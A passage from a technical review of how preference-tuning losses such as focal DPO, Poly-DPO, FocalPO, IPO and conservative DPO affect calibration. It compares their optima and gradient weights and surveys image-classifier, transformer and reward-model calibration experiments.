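Focal DPO multiplies the DPO loss by (1−p)^γ. With γ = 2, the opposing gradients balance at q = 0.63, where the margin is 0.52 and the log-ratio difference is 5.2 nats. The odds therefore rise by a factor of about 180, compared with a million under standard DPO.

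These results assume that annotators label each pair many times, that the language model is flexible enough to give every pair its own margin, and that training reaches the minimum. Kim and colleagues note that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often prevent training from reaching it. The results also assume that one set of rewards can reproduce all the preferences. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 94% prefer A to C. If the real share is 70%, no set of rewards can match all three. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO when differences between scores cannot reproduce the preferences.

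### A focal term as a larger β

Ordinary DPO would also stop at 5.2 nats if β were 0.268 instead of 0.1. This equivalent β stays between 0.267 and 0.270 for agreement rates from 51% to 99%, so it hardly depends on the pair. At the optimum, focal DPO with γ = 2 therefore produces almost the same language model as ordinary DPO with β multiplied by 2.7. This multiplier is close to the 2.75 from Komisarenko and Kull's fitted line.

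The focal term keeps the tuned model closer to the reference, as a larger β does but a temperature fitted after training does not. It also makes the reported preference probabilities too low, but recomputing them with β = 0.268 brings the probability for the 80% pair back to about 0.80.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that while the model is still close to the reference, any smooth loss of this kind balances learning preferences against staying near the reference according to β times a ratio. This ratio is the loss's second derivative divided by the size of its first, both at zero margin. It is 0.5 for DPO and 1.34 for focal DPO with γ = 2, which is again 2.7 times as large.

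Their experiments also suggest that changing the shape of the loss has much the same effect as changing β. They tuned summarisation models with six losses over a range of β. The best win rates were similar across losses, but the best β was about 1 for squared losses and about 10 for the others. They did not test focal loss or measure calibration.

The equivalence concerns where training ends, but the path there differs. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies DPO's gradient. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the log-ratio difference is 0.030 for focal DPO with β = 0.1 and 0.050 for ordinary DPO with the same β. For ordinary DPO with β = 0.268, the supposedly equivalent run, it is 0.134, which is 4.5 times the focal DPO value.

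Differences in speed can even reverse the expected effect of β. When Kruzhilov tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent, the model moved furthest from the reference at β = 0.002. It moved less at β = 0.01, as the theory of the optimum predicts, but barely moved at β = 0.0005 because the gradients were too weak. Adaptive optimisers hide part of this effect by rescaling each step. Anyone who replaces a focal term with a larger β should therefore retune the learning rate.

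Reward models have no β during training, but the scale of their rewards matters in the reinforcement learning that follows. *AdaJudge* (2026) trains a reward model with the ordinary focal factor and also divides the reward margin by a temperature. At the optimum, the focal factor and the temperature have nearly the same effect. Tang and colleagues prove that training a reward model with a given loss and then optimising its reward exactly, under the usual penalty, gives the same language model as applying that loss directly, as in DPO. A focal reward model with γ = 2 should therefore also leave the final model closer to the reference, unless developers reduce the penalty to compensate.

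### Poly-DPO

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, added the Poly-1 term to DPO for image and video generators. Such models cannot easily compute the probability of an image, so p depends instead on how well the tuned and reference models remove noise from the two images. The loss is otherwise the same as for text:

Poly-DPO loss = −log p + α(1−p)

The parameter α is the ε of Poly-1 loss, and it multiplies DPO's gradient weight by the same factor as in a classifier:

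w(p) = (1−p)(1+αp)

When α = −1, the weight is (1−p)², and the pushes balance where η(1−q)² = (1−η)q². The odds q/(1−q) are then the square root of η/(1−η), which halves the margin at every agreement rate. Poly-DPO with α = −1 therefore has the same optimum as DPO with β doubled. For the pair with 80% agreement, q is 0.67 and the margin is 6.9 nats.

Li and colleagues recommend a positive α for noisy data, and α = 8 worked best on Pick-a-Pic V2, a large public set of image preferences. This setting is overconfident at its optimum, giving a probability of 0.71 to pairs with 55% agreement, 0.83 to pairs with 60% and 0.96 to pairs with 80%.

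The property that makes the added term robust to label noise also makes it favour overconfidence. For a single pair, the term is 1 − q under one label and q under the other, so the two values add up to 1. Randomly flipping a fixed share of the labels (less than half) therefore scales down the term's average and adds a constant, which leaves its minimum in the same place. That minimum is at q = 1 whenever more than half of the labels favour the first response. Minimising the term thus gives full confidence in the majority label despite random errors, and a large α moves the minimum of the whole loss towards that extreme. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes an earlier method for noisy labels, ROPO, that adds the same term to the DPO loss.

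Mistaken labels can hide how strongly people agree, but no single error rate would make the higher confidence at α = 8 calibrated for all pairs. If 18% of labels were random errors, a pair with 80% recorded agreement would have about 96% real agreement, which would match the confidence at α = 8. A pair with 60% recorded agreement would need an error rate of 35%. The noise in Pick-a-Pic V2 also seems to come from more than labeling mistakes. When Li and colleagues scored its pairs with five reward models, all five gave the same image the higher score in only 21% of cases. If people disagree because they value different things, a calibrated model's confidence should reflect that disagreement.

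A positive α adds αp(1−p) to each pair's weight. This term is largest at p = 0.5, which fits their explanation that a positive α gives more weight to uncertain pairs and less to those with p near 0 or 1. Relative to DPO, however, the weight grows by a factor of 1 + αp, which is largest for pairs the model already ranks correctly with high confidence. With α = 8, the factor is 8.6 at p = 0.95 and 1.4 at p = 0.05.

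A large α also creates conflicts between pairs. Take A, B and C again, with 80% preferring A to B, 80% preferring B to C and 94% preferring A to C. DPO can match all three preferences, because the first two margins, 1.39 each, add up to the third, 2.77. With α = 8, the best margins for the separate pairs are 3.30, 3.30 and 4.91, but the first two add up to 6.60, so no set of rewards can produce all three. This conflict doesn't occur with α = −1, which halves every margin, and is very small with focal loss.

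### FocalPO

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reversed the idea of focal loss. Earlier work had found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly, although it gives them the most weight. They therefore wanted to spend less of the gradient on those pairs. They began by replacing (1−p)^γ with (1−p)^(−γ), but this often produced undefined gradients, so they used p^γ as an approximation:

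FocalPO loss = −p^γ log p

The product rule gives the gradient weight

w(p) = p^γ (1−p)(1 + γ log p)

In their main experiments, γ = 0.05. For the 80% pair, this loss has a local minimum at q = 0.82, where the margin is 1.54, so a model there is slightly overconfident. The version with (1−p)^(−γ) would have its minimum at q = 0.81.

The approximation also changes the loss at the extremes. As p approaches 0, p^γ shrinks faster than −log p grows, so the loss tends to zero whether the model gets a label completely wrong or completely right. For the 80% pair, the average loss is 0.47 at the local minimum and approaches zero as the margin goes to infinity in either direction. The global minimum therefore lies at the extremes, one of which is complete confidence in the less popular response.

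With γ = 0.05, training is unlikely to reach the region where a step makes a wrong ranking worse. That region begins where the gradient weight changes sign, at log p = −1/γ = −20, which is a margin of about −20. Training starts at a margin of zero, and with β = 0.01, which Liu and colleagues used for a Mistral model, a margin of −20 would need a log-ratio difference of −2,000 nats. A larger γ is much riskier. With γ = 1, the sign changes at p = 0.37, so even slightly misranked pairs would move the wrong way.

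With β = 0.01, the method also changes DPO only mildly. For log-ratio differences between −100 and 100 nats, its weights are between 87% and 97% of DPO's. The largest weight is at a margin of −2.2, where p is 0.10, although the paper places the peak near zero.

Liu and colleagues write that FocalPO makes preference probabilities smoother and curbs overconfidence in wrong rankings, but they did not measure calibration. Their mathematical support is the bound

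FocalPO loss ≤ γ × entropy + (1−γ) × DPO loss

Entropy has a positive sign in the upper bound, so minimising the bound favours more concentrated probabilities, the opposite of the entropy bonus that Mukhoti and colleagues derived for focal loss. The bound does not determine where the loss itself is lowest, but the loss's minimum at 0.82 also points to slightly higher confidence. It is also unclear why giving misranked pairs less weight would curb overconfidence in them, since training then pushes less strongly to reverse the ranking.

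### What the gradient weights imply

The table compares the losses on a pair the model ranks correctly with high confidence (p = 0.95) and one it ranks wrongly with the same confidence (p = 0.05). The last column gives the agreement rate at which the model would settle at 0.95, calculated by applying the balance equation to the two weights.

| Loss | Weight at p = 0.95 | Weight at p = 0.05 | Agreement rate that leads to 0.95 |
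|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Focal DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0004 | 1.13 | 99.97% |
| Poly-DPO, α = −1 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 99.7% |
| Poly-DPO, α = 8 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 76% |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.70 | 93% |
| Label smoothing, 0.9/0.1 | −0.05 | 0.85 | none |

At a 95% preference, DPO weights the wrong ranking 19 times as heavily as the correct one, which matches the 19-to-1 odds. Any loss that shares DPO's optimum must keep this ratio. Shifting weight from misranked pairs to correctly ranked ones, as FocalPO does, makes the model overconfident at the loss's optimum, and the opposite shift makes it underconfident.

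Kim and colleagues construct a family of losses that all have DPO's optimum but weight pairs differently in the gradient. One member has a weight of 1/p, which is 1.05 at p = 0.95 and 20 at p = 0.05. The ratio between these weights is 19, as in DPO, but confident correct rankings receive far more weight than they do in DPO.

### One label per pair

Preference datasets usually have one label for each pair, so the recorded agreement is 100% whatever the real rate. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the consequence with the same 80% example. If the few available labels all favour one response, DPO's optimum gives the other a probability of zero, even when β is set high to keep the model near the reference. A few more labels only partly solve the problem, because three annotators would still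 all agree on 52% of such pairs.

With a single label, no opposing label offsets the gradient, so training stops only where the gradient weight is zero. For DPO, focal DPO and Poly-DPO with α of −1 or more, the weight is nonzero for every p below 1, so the optimal margin is infinite. FocalPO also keeps increasing the margin from any ordinary starting point. With other losses, training stops at a finite margin.

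Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose as a remedy, uses a squared error. With Δ for the log-ratio difference and τ in the role of β,

IPO loss = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²

For τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal log-ratio difference Δ is 5 nats when a pair has one label. With many labels, it is (2η − 1)/(2τ), where η is the agreement rate, or 3 nats for the 80% pair. Solving for η gives η = 0.5 + τΔ, so the right probability can be recovered from Δ with a linear formula. Applying DPO's sigmoid to Δ instead gives 0.57 rather than 0.80, and an ECE computed that way would make IPO look badly underconfident.

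SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). With many labels, the optimal margin is 1 for any agreement rate strictly between 50% and 100%, so it indicates which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is.

Conservative DPO is DPO with label smoothing. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, its optimum is a preference probability of 0.9 for every pair with one label, which is calibrated only if the real agreement rate is 90%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives each pair its own, more informative target, estimated from several votes or from an AI judge. If the estimates are right, the optimum is calibrated.

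The optima compare as follows, with β and τ both 0.1:

| Loss | Sigmoid of the margin, 80% agreement | Log-ratio difference, 80% agreement | Log-ratio difference, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 13.9 | infinite |
| Focal DPO, γ = 2 | 0.63 | 5.2 | infinite |
| Poly-DPO, α = −1 | 0.67 | 6.9 | infinite |
| Poly-DPO, α = 8 | 0.96 | 33.0 | infinite |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.82 (local) | 15.4 (local) | infinite |
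| Conservative DPO, 0.9/0.1 | 0.74 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| IPO | 0.57 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| SLiC | 0.73 | 10.0 | 10.0 or more |

Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, argues that DPO's loss contradicts its own derivation, which implies a finite log-ratio difference, because the loss keeps falling as that difference grows. The contradiction comes more from the labels than from the loss, since DPO has the correct finite optimum when the labels for a pair reflect the real disagreement. Tan's replacement loss targets a margin of 1 for every labelled pair, which stops margins from growing without limit but, like SLiC, treats a narrow majority the same as unanimous agreement.

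No real run reaches an infinite margin. Kruzhilov models training as stopping on a pair once its gradient falls below a small threshold, and a threshold of about 0.0006 fitted his experiments. With that threshold and β = 0.1, DPO would stop at a preference probability of 0.994 and focal DPO with γ = 2 at 0.87. The focal term's smaller gradients therefore lower confidence, as they do in classifiers, even though both losses are minimized at an infinite margin.

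The model also learns from similar pairs with opposite labels, which partly average out, much as they would if each pair had many labels. This averaging is probably stronger in preference tuning than in image classification, because developers often train on the preference data only once, which gives the model little chance to memorise individual labels.

Averaging only works if the data contains examples of disagreement. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested this on Chinese-to-English translations. A model tuned with DPO only on pairs with a clear winner strongly preferred one side of held-out tied pairs. When the training data included ties, the average margin on tied pairs was below 0.4, compared with more than 2.3 on clear pairs. The study measured margins and classification accuracy, not calibration error, but the overconfidence on ties is what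 the one-label problem would produce.

### Why calibrated preferences leave answer probabilities open

DPO's preference probability depends on how far the tuned model's log-odds between two responses have moved from the reference model's, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes explicit. An answer probability depends on the tuned model's log-odds themselves, so the same preference probability can occur with very different answer probabilities.

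Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two short answers, and 80% of annotators prefer the correct one. At DPO's optimum with β = 0.1, the preference probability is 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated. But the odds in favor of the correct answer are a million to one, so its answer probability is 0.999999. If the model is right on 80% of such questions, its answer probabilities are far too high. Focal DPO with γ = 2 slightly improves answer calibration by lowering the answer probability to 0.994, but it worsens preference calibration by lowering the preference probability to 0.63.

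The two probabilities would be equal if β were 1 and the reference model gave the answers equal odds. If the reference model instead favours the rejected answer by 20 nats, moving the log-odds 13.9 nats toward the preferred answer leaves the rejected answer ahead by 6.1 nats. The preference probability is still a calibrated 0.80, but the model's probability of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one is 0.002. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a similar result for IPO. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ), a model with zero loss on the pair still gives that answer a higher probability.

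Accurate preference probabilities do not guarantee good text either. In a toy problem with 100 possible responses, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* found that conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, but its most likely response had a low reward. Ordinary DPO put more probability on high-reward responses.

Most preference pairs contain full replies, and the log-ratio difference is a sum over all their tokens. If tuning spread 13.9 nats evenly over two replies of 300 tokens each, each token's log-probability would change by only about 0.02 nats. The formulas do not determine how such small changes affect the probability of a multiple-choice letter that never appeared in the preference data, because that depends on how the network generalises.

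## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Most of the evidence that focal loss improves calibration comes from image classification. Researchers train the same network on the same photographs with different losses, then measure the ECE on held-out photographs of the same kind. Label smoothing, focal loss and a bonus for high entropy remain the most popular losses for improving calibration, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). A loss that gives a low ECE on held-out photographs may give a higher one on corrupted or unfamiliar images.

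### Focal loss on small photographs

Mukhoti and colleagues ran the experiments that several later papers copy. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained one of these networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained two text classifiers. They compared focal loss with cross-entropy; label smoothing with α = 0.05; Brier loss, which trains on the squared error of the probabilities; and MMCE, which adds a differentiable estimate of the calibration error to cross-entropy.

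The experiments tested focal loss with γ fixed at 3 and with a rule that sets γ for each example. The rule sets γ to 5 when p, the probability the network gives the correct class, is below 0.2, and to 3 otherwise. Focal loss multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy by a factor that falls below 1 once p passes about 0.2 for γ = 5, or about 0.25 for γ = 3. The rule therefore gives poorly fitted examples a larger gradient than cross-entropy does, and the rest a smaller one.

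The table gives the ECE in percent for their 50-layer network, ResNet-50, before and after temperature scaling. They chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on validation data, which gave stronger baselines than choosing it by cross-entropy.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Brier loss | MMCE | Label smoothing | Focal, γ = 3 | Focal, varying γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.35 → 1.35 | 1.82 → 1.08 | 4.56 → 1.19 | 2.96 → 1.67 | 1.48 → 1.42 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
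| CIFAR-100 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 6.52 → 3.64 | 15.32 → 2.38 | 7.81 → 4.01 | 5.13 → 1.97 | 4.50 → 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32 → 5.48 | 4.44 → 4.13 | 13.01 → 5.55 | 15.23 → 6.51 | 1.87 → 1.87 | 1.76 → 1.76 |

Before temperature scaling, focal loss cut the ECE by at least 64% on all three datasets, and error rates stayed within a percentage point of those with cross-entropy. Brier loss came closest to focal loss, and in the CIFAR-10 runs for which Mukhoti and colleagues computed confidence intervals, it was the only other method whose ECE was not clearly different.

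Varying γ made little difference on images. The resulting ECE was always within one point of the ECE with γ = 3, and it was higher in three of the nine image experiments.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which is to stop training before the network becomes overconfident. The cross-entropy network from the point in training with the lowest validation ECE had a lower test ECE than the fully trained network, but it made significantly more errors.

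### Where focal loss overshoots

Focal loss lowers confidence whether or not the network is overconfident. The varying-γ rule also lowered it too far in Mukhoti and colleagues' film-review experiment, though by less than a fixed γ of 3 did. In *AdaFocal*, Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) found a much larger effect on ImageNet, where the same rule raised the ECE of three networks from 1–3% to 16–20%. The networks trained with cross-entropy had best temperatures of 0.88, 1.00 and 1.00, so they were not overconfident.

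Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning*, saw the same on a two-class medical task. They trained a network to detect lung cancer in CT scans of 5,344 patients, 606 of whom had it. With γ = 2, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.5%, but the ECE rose from 1.7% to 16.2%. If all of that error is underconfidence, as the theory predicts, the network's average confidence was about 75%.

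| Data and network | Source | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Tree-LSTM | Mukhoti and colleagues | 7.37 → 2.62 | 9.19 → 1.83 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ghosh and colleagues | 2.93 → 1.50 | 16.77 → 2.62 |
| Lung scans, ResNet-18 | Gao and colleagues | 1.72 → 1.72 | 16.16 → 1.54 |

The same γ can also be too weak. Gao and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 in which the rarest class had 1% as many training images as the most common. Cross-entropy gave an ECE of 20.2% on this dataset, and focal loss with γ = 2 lowered it only to 12.2%. These results fit the offset account, in which the best γ depends on the size of the generalisation gap.

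Combining remedies for overconfidence can also overshoot. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on the ordinary CIFAR-10, mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered ECE from 3.6% to 2.9%, and focal loss alone lowered it to 1.2%. With both, the network became so underconfident that ECE rose to 27.9%. Adding a focal term is therefore risky when the training recipe already lowers confidence.

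### Losses that adjust the correction

Ghosh and colleagues also found that no single γ suits all of one network's predictions. They sorted validation images by confidence into 15 bins of equal size. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, γ = 4 gave the lowest overall ECE but made a middle bin underconfident. That bin was better calibrated at γ = 3, which still left the least confident bin overconfident.

Their method, AdaFocal, therefore gives each bin its own γ and updates it after every pass through the training data:

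new γ = old γ × e^(average confidence − accuracy)

If a bin has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, AdaFocal raises its γ by 10.5%. If the bin is underconfident, γ falls, and once it drops below 0.2, AdaFocal switches to inverse focal loss, which raises confidence. On CIFAR-10, γ settled near 1 for the most confident bins and near its cap of 20 for the least confident. On ImageNet, AdaFocal ended up using inverse focal loss for most bins. With ResNet-50, AdaFocal's ECE was 1.9% on ImageNet and 1.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.8% and 5.6% for the varying-γ rule.

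AdaFocal uses validation labels throughout training, so the fair comparison is with cross-entropy plus temperature scaling, which also uses them. Even without temperature scaling, AdaFocal had the lower ECE in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and network, all except ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Dual focal loss needs no such feedback. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration*, point out that focal loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. If that is 0.5, the loss is the same whether one rival class has 0.49 or many share the rest. They add the probability of the runner-up, r, which is the largest probability below that of the correct class:

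dual focal loss = −(1 − p + r)^γ log p

With γ = 5 and p = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.95 when the runner-up's probability r is 0.49 and 0.05 when r is 0.05. The loss therefore stays high when the runner-up is close, which pushes the network to widen the gap. With two classes, a correctly ranked pair always has r = 1 − p, so r adds no information beyond p.

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, dual focal loss gave ResNet-50 an ECE of 1.1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. The best temperature was 1.0 in all ten combinations they tried. Dual focal loss and AdaFocal each had the lower ECE in four of eight comparisons, but the two sets of figures use different binning. The dual focal figures use bins of equal width, while the AdaFocal figures match those Ghosh and colleagues computed with bins holding equal numbers of samples. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the reported ECE is 0.46% for dual focal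 loss and 0.66% for AdaFocal, but dual focal loss also scores 0.66% when its bins hold equal numbers of samples.

Tao and colleagues used one random seed. The same three researchers and a fourth later retrained networks with every loss, using three seeds (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*). In all nine combinations of dataset and network, dual focal loss, this time with γ = 5 throughout, had a higher ECE than first reported. On Tiny-ImageNet, its ECE was 6.7% instead of 1.5%.

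Their new loss starts from a different criticism of focal loss. Multiplying the loss by (1−p)^γ does not multiply the gradient by the same amount, because the multiplier itself changes with p. With γ = 2, the gradient's weight relative to cross-entropy peaks near p = 0.1, so the examples that the network gets most badly wrong don't receive the largest weight. Lin, Tao and colleagues apply the weight directly to the gradient instead. Doing this with the focal weight lowered ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 1.26% to 0.88%, and accuracy went from 95.0% to 94.7%. They then replace 1 − p with a form of the Brier score, which takes the probabilities of all classes into account. Four of their nine combinations show how much the ranking varies:

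| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Focal, varying γ | Dual focal loss | Brier-weighted gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 18.05 → 3.05 | 5.53 → 2.57 | 2.54 → 2.56 | 1.59 → 1.59 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 19.10 → 3.43 | 3.38 → 1.30 | 4.68 → 1.83 | 1.62 → 1.61 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 3.35 → 0.94 | 1.84 → 1.04 | 3.32 → 1.16 | 1.46 → 1.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 14.94 → 5.16 | 2.18 → 2.18 | 6.71 → 2.28 | 4.57 → 1.47 |

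Before temperature scaling, the new loss beat the varying-γ rule in eight of the nine cases. After scaling, however, the table shows another loss ahead of the new one on DenseNet and on Wide-ResNet, where plain cross-entropy has the lowest ECE.

The balance equation for a preference pair also contradicts the argument by Lin, Tao and colleagues that their loss reaches the true probabilities at convergence. With two classes and the ordinary Brier score, the weight on the margin is proportional to (1−p)³, so the predicted probability for a pair with 80% agreement converges to 0.61 (odds of 4^(1/3)). With focal loss at γ = 2, it converges to 0.63. On pairs with repeated labels, their loss would therefore be slightly more underconfident than the focal loss it replaces.

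### Poly-1 loss

Leng and colleagues chose ε by accuracy. When they trained EfficientNetV2-L, a large image classifier, on ImageNet-21K, the version with about 21,000 classes, ε = 2 raised accuracy from 45.8% to 46.4%, while ε = −1 lowered it by 0.9 points. When they fine-tuned the same network on the ordinary 1,000-class ImageNet, ε = 2 raised accuracy from 86.8% to 87.2%. A negative ε worked better for Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. Setting ε = −1 raised its average recall for bounding boxes, a measure of how many objects it finds, from 47.2% to 49.7%, but raised average precision by only 0.3 points.

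The PolyLoss paper attributes the opposite signs of ε to the models' confidence, which it describes as too low on ImageNet-21K and too high in Mask R-CNN. The chosen values of ε raised confidence in the first case and lowered it in the second, as intended.

However, the Poly-1 experiments measured confidence as the average probability of the correct class, which cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated. Suppose a calibrated two-class model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, for an average of 0.68. Comparing that average with the accuracy of 0.80 would make the model look underconfident. The average also rises when a model becomes more accurate, even if its calibration doesn't change. Any claim about whether Poly-1 lowered the ECE in either experiment is therefore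 an inference.

Poly-1's accuracy gain also depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With ResNet-50 on the 1,000-class ImageNet, Poly-1 raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.7%. When Leng and colleagues doubled the weight decay, Poly-1 reached 77.1% while cross-entropy stayed at 76.3%. Weight decay also affects calibration, so a test of Poly-1's effect on the ECE would need to hold weight decay fixed or tune it for each loss. Later studies have not always tuned ε. *Don't stop me now* (2026), which studies when to stop training, includes Poly-1 as one of three losses and sets ε to 1.

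### What remains after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling removes most, but not all, of focal loss's advantage on small photographs. Across Mukhoti and colleagues' 11 combinations of dataset and network, including two text classifiers, the average ECE before scaling was 11.8% with cross-entropy and 4.0% with focal loss under the varying-γ rule. After scaling, the averages were 2.7% and 1.7%, and focal loss still had the lower ECE in every combination.

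Other groups found similar results on small images. In Lin, Tao and colleagues' experiments, the varying-γ rule beat cross-entropy after scaling in eight of nine combinations. Gao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.65% for focal loss and 0.75% for cross-entropy on the standard CIFAR-10, but 2.3% for focal loss and 2.0% for cross-entropy on the version with rare classes. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the rule did better in all 12 comparisons on smaller image and text datasets and worse in all three on ImageNet. On ImageNet, a temperature of about 0.7 corrected most of the underconfidence from focal loss, but the ECE was still higher than with cross-entropy.

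The advantage also depends on how well the baseline is trained. On Tiny-ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy misclassified 49.8% of images and had an ECE of 5.5% after scaling. Ghosh and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained the same way, misclassified 42.9% and had an ECE of 3.7%. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a deeper ResNet-110, which had an ECE of 1.93% with cross-entropy after scaling and 1.88% with the varying-γ rule.

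The method of choosing the temperature also affects the ECE. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose a separate temperature for each image, using cross-entropy as its loss. Between the 30th and 80th passes through the data, cross-entropy fell by 15% while the ECE rose by 8%. A baseline whose temperature is chosen by cross-entropy may therefore have a higher ECE than it would with a different temperature, which would exaggerate the benefit of a new loss.

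One argument against focal loss is that it hides how difficult each example is, which leaves temperature scaling less information to work with. If so, inverse focal loss should do better after scaling. Tao and colleagues tested this in ten combinations. After scaling, inverse focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in six of them, but a lower ECE than the varying-γ rule in only two. If focal loss does discard useful information, it discards too little to cancel its advantage on these datasets.

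Newer comparisons are less favourable to focal loss. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, compared cross-entropy with six other training methods, including focal loss and label smoothing, and applied the same five corrections to each. Their own method, NeSCal, adds a penalty to cross-entropy when the network makes different predictions for inputs it represents as similar. After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest test cross-entropy in seven of eight image and tabular settings, so focal loss could have been best in at most one.

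The reasoning behind NeSCal suggests that its penalty complements temperature scaling. A single temperature can correct an error that all predictions share, such as general overconfidence, but not errors that differ between similar inputs, which the penalty reduces. Focal loss acts mostly on the shared error, so it overlaps more with temperature scaling. But Horowitz and Gal chose settings and ranked methods by cross-entropy, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. NeSCal was less competitive on ECE before scaling.

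Even a loss designed for calibration may improve it little more than temperature scaling does. In *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), a loss that penalises calibration error directly achieved calibration comparable to that of temperature scaling. The loss does let developers train on all their data instead of holding some back to fit a temperature, which matters in medicine because labelled scans are scarce. Focal loss offers the same advantage only if developers already know a suitable γ.

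### Pretrained transformers and text classifiers

Nearly all of these networks are convolutional and start from random weights. Preference tuning starts from a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and there is less evidence for pretrained transformers.

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, to sort messages from 20 online discussion groups by topic. Cross-entropy and focal loss with the varying-γ rule gave similar ECEs, 8.5% and 8.6%, but cross-entropy left the model overconfident (best temperature 1.44) and focal loss left it underconfident (0.80). On the same data, a small convolutional network trained from scratch needed a temperature of 3.78 with cross-entropy and was still overconfident with focal loss. The pretrained model was less overconfident to begin with, and a γ chosen for small image networks was too strong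 for it.

After temperature scaling, focal loss was slightly better calibrated than cross-entropy on BERT, with an ECE of 3.9% against 4.5%, but it misclassified more messages (17.6% against 16.1%). AdaFocal reached an ECE of 4.0% without scaling, but it also made more errors than cross-entropy. Someone who needs both accuracy and calibration might reasonably prefer cross-entropy with a fitted temperature here.

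Guo, Tao and colleagues found that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 tended to be underconfident on ImageNet images where its top class was far ahead of the second. A loss that lowered confidence on those images would make this underconfidence worse.

Horowitz and Gal included RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, but trained only a small classifier on its fixed representations of Amazon reviews. NeSCal's improvements over cross-entropy were smaller on text than on images, and other training methods achieved lower test cross-entropy. Because RoBERTa's weights did not change after fine-tuning, the experiment provides little evidence of how a different loss would affect a transformer when all its weights are trained.

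The most recent evidence comes from *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), in which a language model trains repeatedly on its own answers. With focal loss and an outdated temperature, the model had an ECE of 14.7%. Choosing a new temperature without labels lowered this to 9.4%, close to the 9.0% of standard training. The focal-loss model also separated right answers from wrong ones better. After recalibration, it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 75.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for standard training.

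That difference is useful because temperature scaling cannot produce it on a two-way choice. Dividing every reward margin by the same number changes the preference probabilities but not their order. A reward model that gained this kind of separation from a focal term would therefore keep it after temperature scaling, even if the focal term had made the model underconfident.

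## Controlled experiments on reward models

Most papers that change a reward model's loss aim to improve ranking accuracy and test for it. Calibration has received less attention. In 2024, Shen and colleagues found only one earlier paper that measured it in reward models.

### Computing ECE from rewards

Shen and colleagues compute a reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) by including each pair's preference probability in both orders. Using only the labelled winner's probability can make an overconfident model look well calibrated.

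Suppose a model scores ten pairs of responses. It gives the higher-scoring response in each pair a probability of 0.80, and that response matches the label in eight of the ten pairs, so the model is calibrated. If we compute ECE using only the probability of the labelled winner, we get eight predictions at 0.80 that all count as correct and two at 0.20 that all count as wrong, so the ECE is 0.20. If we then scale up the rewards until the model gives each higher-scoring response a probability of 0.99, it is still right on only eight pairs, but the ECE computed this way falls to 0.01.

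| Probabilities entered | ECE of the model reporting 0.80 | ECE of the model reporting 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled winner only | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Both orders of each pair | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The wrong method therefore rewards overconfidence. It would make a focal term or label smoothing look harmful even where they improved calibration.

### Label noise and a lower ECE

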